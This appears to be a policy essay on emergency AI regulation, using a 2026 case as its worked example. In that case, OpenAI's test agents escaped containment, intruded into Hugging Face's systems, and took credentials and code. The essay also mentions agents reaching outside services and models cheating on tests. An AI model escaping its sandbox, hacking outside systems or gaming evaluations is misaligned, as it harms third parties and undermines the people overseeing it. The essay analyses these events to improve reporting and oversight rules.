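Reactions to real emergency rules also can't easily show how speed affects public trust. When the Biden administration issued its workplace vaccination rule without first taking public comment, people might have objected to vaccination, Biden, the cost or the procedure. Researchers use invented examples because they can change one of these factors at a time.

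Feinstein and Walters acknowledge as a limitation that participants learn things most people would never hear about, but reply that people do look into procedure once a decision hurts them. This reply is more convincing for AI than for pilots' retirement. When Anthropic's models went offline in June, the customers who lost access had an obvious reason to ask how the government had made its decision, and news outlets soon published the letter.

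### The companies and experts who watch procedure

Bagley's doubt doesn't apply to the companies that a rule would bind, which employ people to follow agencies. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski report that regulated companies and business groups take part in the comment process at much higher rates than public interest groups. Smaller companies, independent experts and most of the people a rule is supposed to protect usually don't take part.

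It is less clear that having a say in a rule makes these insiders accept it. In negotiated rulemaking, an agency brings the interested groups together to draft a proposal. Jody Freeman and Laura Langbein, whose work Feinstein and Walters discuss, argue that people who take part see the process as more legitimate even when they don't get the outcome they wanted. But Cary Coglianese found that companies and others challenge negotiated rules in court about as often as ordinary ones. A leading AI developer might think better of an agency that consulted it and still sue over an expensive rule.

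Skipping formal comment probably harms people regulators already rarely hear from more than it harms large developers. In an emergency, officials will call the large developers because they need their help and know whom to ask. They may not call a small company that built its product on one of those developers' models, or a researcher who had found the same flaw elsewhere. An open comment period lets these people contribute without being invited.

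Officials can reduce this problem without waiting months. ACUS, the government's adviser on procedure, says outreach "may be especially important" when an agency skips notice and comment. The pilot experiment offers some support. People scored the agency higher when it held a mediated discussion among airline executives, union leaders, safety advocates and passengers than when it only invited comments, even if the discussion was the sole outside input.

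An AI regulator could hold a similar meeting by video within a few days, with developers, independent researchers, business customers and consumer groups. The regulator might get better information as well as more acceptance. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski point out that agencies make many of their most important choices before they publish a proposal, and are widely thought to resist major changes afterwards. A short conversation while officials are still deciding what to require could be more useful than a long comment period later.

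The meeting would have to include more than the industry. Feinstein and Walters didn't test how people react to a private call between officials and the companies they are about to regulate, and there is little reason to expect the public to like one.

### Secrecy and missing reasons

An agency that acts within days can still explain what it did and why, and experiments by the law professor Edward Stiglitz suggest that this helps public trust. In one set, participants judged how someone had divided a resource. They found the decision more satisfactory, fair and honest when the decision-maker had to give a reason, particularly if a court might review it.

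Explanations may also account for part of Feinstein's results. The description of expert staff mentioned a technical report explaining the policy, and the description of public comment mentioned a report answering the commenters, so the results can't separate the value of experts or comments from the value of an explanation. This is fairly good news for a regulator in a hurry, because it can publish a short technical explanation on the day it acts but can't spend months collecting comments.

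The US government has chosen to explain very little about its voluntary reviews of new AI models, and has kept the framework for them secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that it is reasonable to check powerful models before release, but objects that outsiders can't tell which models the review covers, how long it can last, who gets early access, how a developer can contest a decision, or what the public will learn.

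Some secrecy is necessary, since a published list of tests would help developers prepare for them and might help attackers too. De Mooy points to older export controls as a better model. For decades the government published the encryption strength or computing performance that brought a product under control, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review without revealing how they test for them.

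Who gets early access may matter most for trust. De Mooy says that about 100 organisations have it and that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. A bank or hospital that gets a model early can find and fix its own weaknesses before attackers can use the same model. Without published criteria, a company left off the list can't tell whether officials considered it less important, overlooked it or preferred a better-connected competitor.

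The Brennan Center gives reasons to take that last possibility seriously. Some AI developers have donated large sums to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. David Sacks reportedly helped to delay the June order after leaving the White House, and dropped his opposition when officials cut the review period from 90 days to 30. This doesn't prove that anyone bought favourable treatment, but the government can't convincingly show otherwise when the process is secret.

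Secret reviews also require the public to trust the government, and few Americans do. In a 2024 Pew survey that Feinstein and Walters cite, only 22 percent said they trusted the government to do what is right always or most of the time. The survey wasn't about AI, and people may trust technical agencies more than "the government". But the administration has weakened one such agency. CISA, the cybersecurity agency that helps run the reviews, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. Feinstein's results suggest that expertise is what most reliably makes agency decisions seem legitimate, so those losses could reduce public confidence as well as technical skill.

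Most of what De Mooy asks for would take little time during an emergency. Officials could write the criteria in advance, and a developer would get a written explanation with only the sensitive parts removed. The public would get prompt notice of any restriction and yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed and how long the reviews took.

The hardest proposal to accept is that a developer should be free to release its model if the government misses the deadline. This would stop officials from delaying a product indefinitely without giving a reason, and the current arrangement is supposed to be voluntary anyway. But an understaffed agency could miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through. De Mooy would allow officials to keep restricting a model after the deadline if they cited a legal power and gave their reasons. That seems a sensible compromise, but it works only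 if the government has such a power.

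## A worked case: the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. No American agency responded with a binding rule. The case raises the questions of whether an agency could have issued one and whether it would have helped.

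### What happened and who knew

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, meaning each copy worked through a task in many steps with little supervision. It had also switched off some of the usual safeguards. The agents had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they found a previously unknown flaw in software connected to the test environment and got online on 8 July. They then looked for the answers to the test, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, which cites an independent report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

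Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and told law enforcement before publishing its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The disclosure blamed an autonomous AI system but said the model was still unknown. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It discovered its own connection to the intrusion on 20 July, while investigating an alert about other agents, and announced it the next day, calling the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026).

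Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed by 23 July, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). Combs (2026) reported the same day in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI had declined to comment. Neither account suggests that officials knew of OpenAI's role before the company announced it.

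OpenAI's own staff had seen warning signs for weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents got around restrictions and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team noticed at about this time |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents in a hacking test | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI's security staff, who fixed the flaw and let tests resume on 7 July |
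| 8–13 July | Agents got online through a different flaw and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected an intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | The public and law enforcement, but not whose model it was |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | Everyone |

No American law clearly required OpenAI to report any of this. According to Mission Local, a California official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the state's AI safety law. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California, New York and Illinois all define a reportable incident in the same four ways. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that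 deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

It is hard to say whether the agents deceived OpenAI or just tried everything that might work. It is even harder to show that a break-in with limited damage made a catastrophe more likely. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't settle such questions without an investigation, which a report should set off. Congress has passed no law on reporting AI incidents, although the EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

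### A hypothetical ten-day rule

What follows is hypothetical. Suppose the Commerce Department, which has both an AI testing body and the export-control office, had wanted a rule binding every frontier developer by 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's announcement. The rule would have two parts:

- A developer must tell the department within 24 hours of discovering that one of its models has entered an outside system without permission.
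- A developer must suspend live internet access in high-risk tests, such as tests of hacking ability with safeguards switched off, until someone has checked that its safeguards work.

**Days 1 to 3: finding legal authority.** The department's export powers are its fastest, but a developer that tests a model on its own computers in California isn't obviously exporting anything. The department could try to impose the reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, as the Biden administration did in 2023, but the President would have to order it again. It would find no clear authority for the suspension. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on day 2, wouldn't have helped even if it had already been law, because it excludes incidents during structured testing.

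Officials could threaten each developer with an export letter like Anthropic's unless it agreed to both measures. That would probably work, and faster than a rule. But it would rely on private bargains, cover only the companies the department had thought of, and stretch the export statute even further than the June letter did.

The two measures therefore need judging twice, first under existing law and then assuming Congress had given the department clear power over dangerous tests.

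**In days 3 to 6**, the department would document the danger. It would have unusually good evidence about the break-in, since both companies had published accounts of it, but nearly all of that evidence concerned one developer. To justify a rule for the whole industry, officials would need to know whether other developers ran similar tests, how they contained the models, and whether that containment had ever failed.

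The quickest way to find out whether other developers had had similar incidents would be to phone them. Arnold and Llerena list questions about the OpenAI incident that would suit such a call, including how long the developer took to detect the breach and whether it had seen anything similar before. Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own on 30 July (day 9), and Meta followed in August. Asking both companies directly on day 3 might have revealed some of this in time, though neither would have had to answer.

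**On days 6 to 8, the department would draft the good cause finding.** Courts look for a specific danger that would do harm during a comment period. The department could truthfully write that models being tested had broken into another company, and that their developer took a week after the intrusion ended to realise it was responsible. If the phone calls had confirmed that other developers were still running similar tests, the department could add that too.

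The department would be sensible to publish the two measures as separate rules, each with its own finding, so that a court could cancel one and leave the other in force. It would also have to justify skipping the usual wait after publication. That wait might be 60 days for the suspension, because interrupting tests at every leading developer could plausibly cost $100 million, which would make the suspension a major rule.

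**Days 8 to 10 would be for getting approval and publishing.** The White House would have to finish its review in two days. It can move that quickly, as it did with the road-safety agency's crash reports, but this White House probably wouldn't have wanted to. Asked about AI controls in late July, Trump said of the developers, "I don't want to restrict them from doing great work here," according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*. Axios reported that the final version of the administration's secret testing framework, which companies saw in early August, had no process for public incident reporting.

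The rule would most likely have failed on day 8 for political reasons. The legal questions still matter because another president might approve it.

### Comments and a stay request

If the department had published the rule on Friday 31 July and allowed 30 days for comments, the comment period would have run until 30 August. OpenAI's technical report and METR's review both came out in late August, so commenters could have used much better information than the department had when it wrote the rule.

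They would have found a serious mistake in the suspension. Turning off live internet access would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI thought the agents were already offline. Anthropic hadn't meant its models to have access either, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In Meta's case, an outside testing company had made a setup error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. In all three cases, the barrier failed or was missing. A useful rule would forbid the test until someone had tried hard to get past the barrier and failed.

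A careful official could have caught this mistake before publication, since OpenAI's first statement described the test environment as highly isolated. But it's an easy mistake to make in a week, when cutting off internet access seems like the obvious remedy.

The most likely challenger would have been a developer that had no incident of its own but would bear the burden of another company's. OpenAI itself might not have sued, since by late August it was asking California to require monitoring of models during development and stronger cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). If a court had moved as fast as the D.C. Circuit did on truck licences, it would have ruled on a stay by 14 September.

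### The reporting duty

Under existing law, the strongest challenge to the reporting duty is that the Defense Production Act doesn't authorise it. A judge could easily agree.

Even with clear authority, the department would face an awkward objection to its claim of good cause. OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion on 20 July and told the public on 21 July, so a 24-hour deadline would have gained almost nothing. Arnold and Llerena suggest that incidents like this one could have longer deadlines, so that a company's staff can focus on stopping the harm.

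The department could change what triggers a report. If developers had to report whenever a model got around restrictions on its internet access, the reporting period would have started around 26 May, more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The first report could be a few lines long, and the company could send the details once it had the problem under control. Arnold and Llerena propose the same two-stage approach for cases where a full report would get in the way.

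The reporting duty would probably stay in force, because even a judge who doubted the department's authority would struggle to see how a short confidential notice irreparably harms a company. Without a stay, the department would have time to answer the comments and issue a final rule, which would come on 15 December at the pace of the truck licence rule. A court could still strike down the duty later for lack of statutory authority, but the duty would very likely survive if Congress had clearly granted the power.

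### The suspension

The department would probably lose a court challenge to the suspension quickly under existing law, because no statute clearly lets it tell a developer how to run its own tests. A developer could also show that weeks of lost research would put it behind its competitors, and that winning in court later wouldn't repair the harm. A court would most likely stay the suspension by mid-September.

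If Congress had granted the power, the case would be much closer. The department would argue that another break-in could happen during a comment period, which is plausible because several developers have already had one. The strongest challenge would then be to the phrase "until someone has checked that its safeguards work", because the rule doesn't specify who does the checking or what counts as passing. A court could well find the rule arbitrary, since the Commerce Department's security standards for AI agents are still unfinished and developers might wait indefinitely for an inspection that nobody knew how to carry out.

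The suspension could also make people less safe. OpenAI runs these tests to learn what a model can do before releasing it, and uses the results to design safeguards. If the rule stopped the tests altogether, developers would know less about their most dangerous models.

A better version would let tests continue on computers with no physical or indirect route to the internet. For tests on other computers, it would accept a check by a qualified outside tester against a short published list and set a deadline for the department to object. With clear statutory authority, this version would probably survive a legal challenge, at least for tests of hacking ability, while the original wording probably wouldn't.

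### How different facts would change the answer

If only OpenAI had had an incident, an order to OpenAI would have made more sense than a rule. Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures make the industry-wide rule much easier to defend, because they suggest that developers in general were bad at containing models during tests. Meta's came in early August, just after the hypothetical deadline. Ten days was probably too fast for the suspension. A department that waited another ten days would have had far better evidence with little added legal risk, since the Supreme Court accepted two months of preparation for the health-worker vaccination rule.

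The amount of harm matters too. Hugging Face had an intrusion to clean up, but it found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. Suppose OpenAI had stopped the agents on 5 July, when they had taken over an internal service but hadn't yet broken into Hugging Face's production systems. The department could still have made a decent case for requiring reports, because it would want to know about near misses. Its case for an immediate suspension would have rested mostly on a prediction. If the agents had shut down a hospital, few judges would have questioned the emergency, but the department would still have had no statute authorizing the suspension.

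A risk known for months weakens an agency's claim of good cause mainly if the agency itself knew about it. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May, but that delay wouldn't count against a department that heard nothing until July. It would support the reporting duty, because it shows that a company can notice a warning and misjudge it. A challenger could point out that METR had publicly reported months earlier that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. That probably wouldn't defeat a rule issued in July, because cheating on a test is very different from breaking into another company.

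The department would find it harder to justify the same rule now. By late January 2027 it would have known about the Hugging Face intrusion for six months, long enough to put its claim of good cause at risk, so it would need to rely on a newer incident.

Having the suspension expire after 60 days wouldn't create good cause, but it would limit the cost to developers and remove the fear of waiting forever for an inspection. A judge might also be less inclined to step in, since the rule would end on 29 September. Sixty days would be too short for the reporting duty, which costs little and which the department would mainly want for rare events that might not happen in any given two months.

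### What happened without a rule

OpenAI restricted its own tests sooner than any agency could have. On 20 July, before announcing anything, it began cutting off the affected research systems from outside networks, then decided case by case which work could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a hold on its largest planned training run. Under OpenAI's new monitoring system, staff should pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

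A rule published on 31 July would therefore have required OpenAI to do what it was mostly doing already. It would mainly have affected other developers, who weren't bound by OpenAI's decisions.

OpenAI's precautions failed again on 20 September, when an agent in a training run found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," OpenAI said. It stopped that run and then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with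 internet blocked* (2026).

That incident would have fallen on day 51 of a 60-day suspension, giving the department a good reason to renew it. But OpenAI might not have had to report the incident under the reporting duty as first drafted, because using a public chatbot doesn't necessarily count as breaking into anything. The broader trigger, getting around restrictions on internet access, would have covered it.

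Voluntary disclosure worked less well than voluntary restraint. Anthropic and Meta came forward. But in September, according to Mission Local, Reuters tied OpenAI to another incident it hadn't disclosed, in which agents had hijacked a German website in May. METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that reviewed the Hugging Face incident, were in no position to find the May incident because they had agreed to examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July and not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked.

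The reporting duty would therefore have added more than the suspension, even though it seems milder. The department would have learned about the German website only if the rule had also required developers to report intrusions they already knew about when it took effect.
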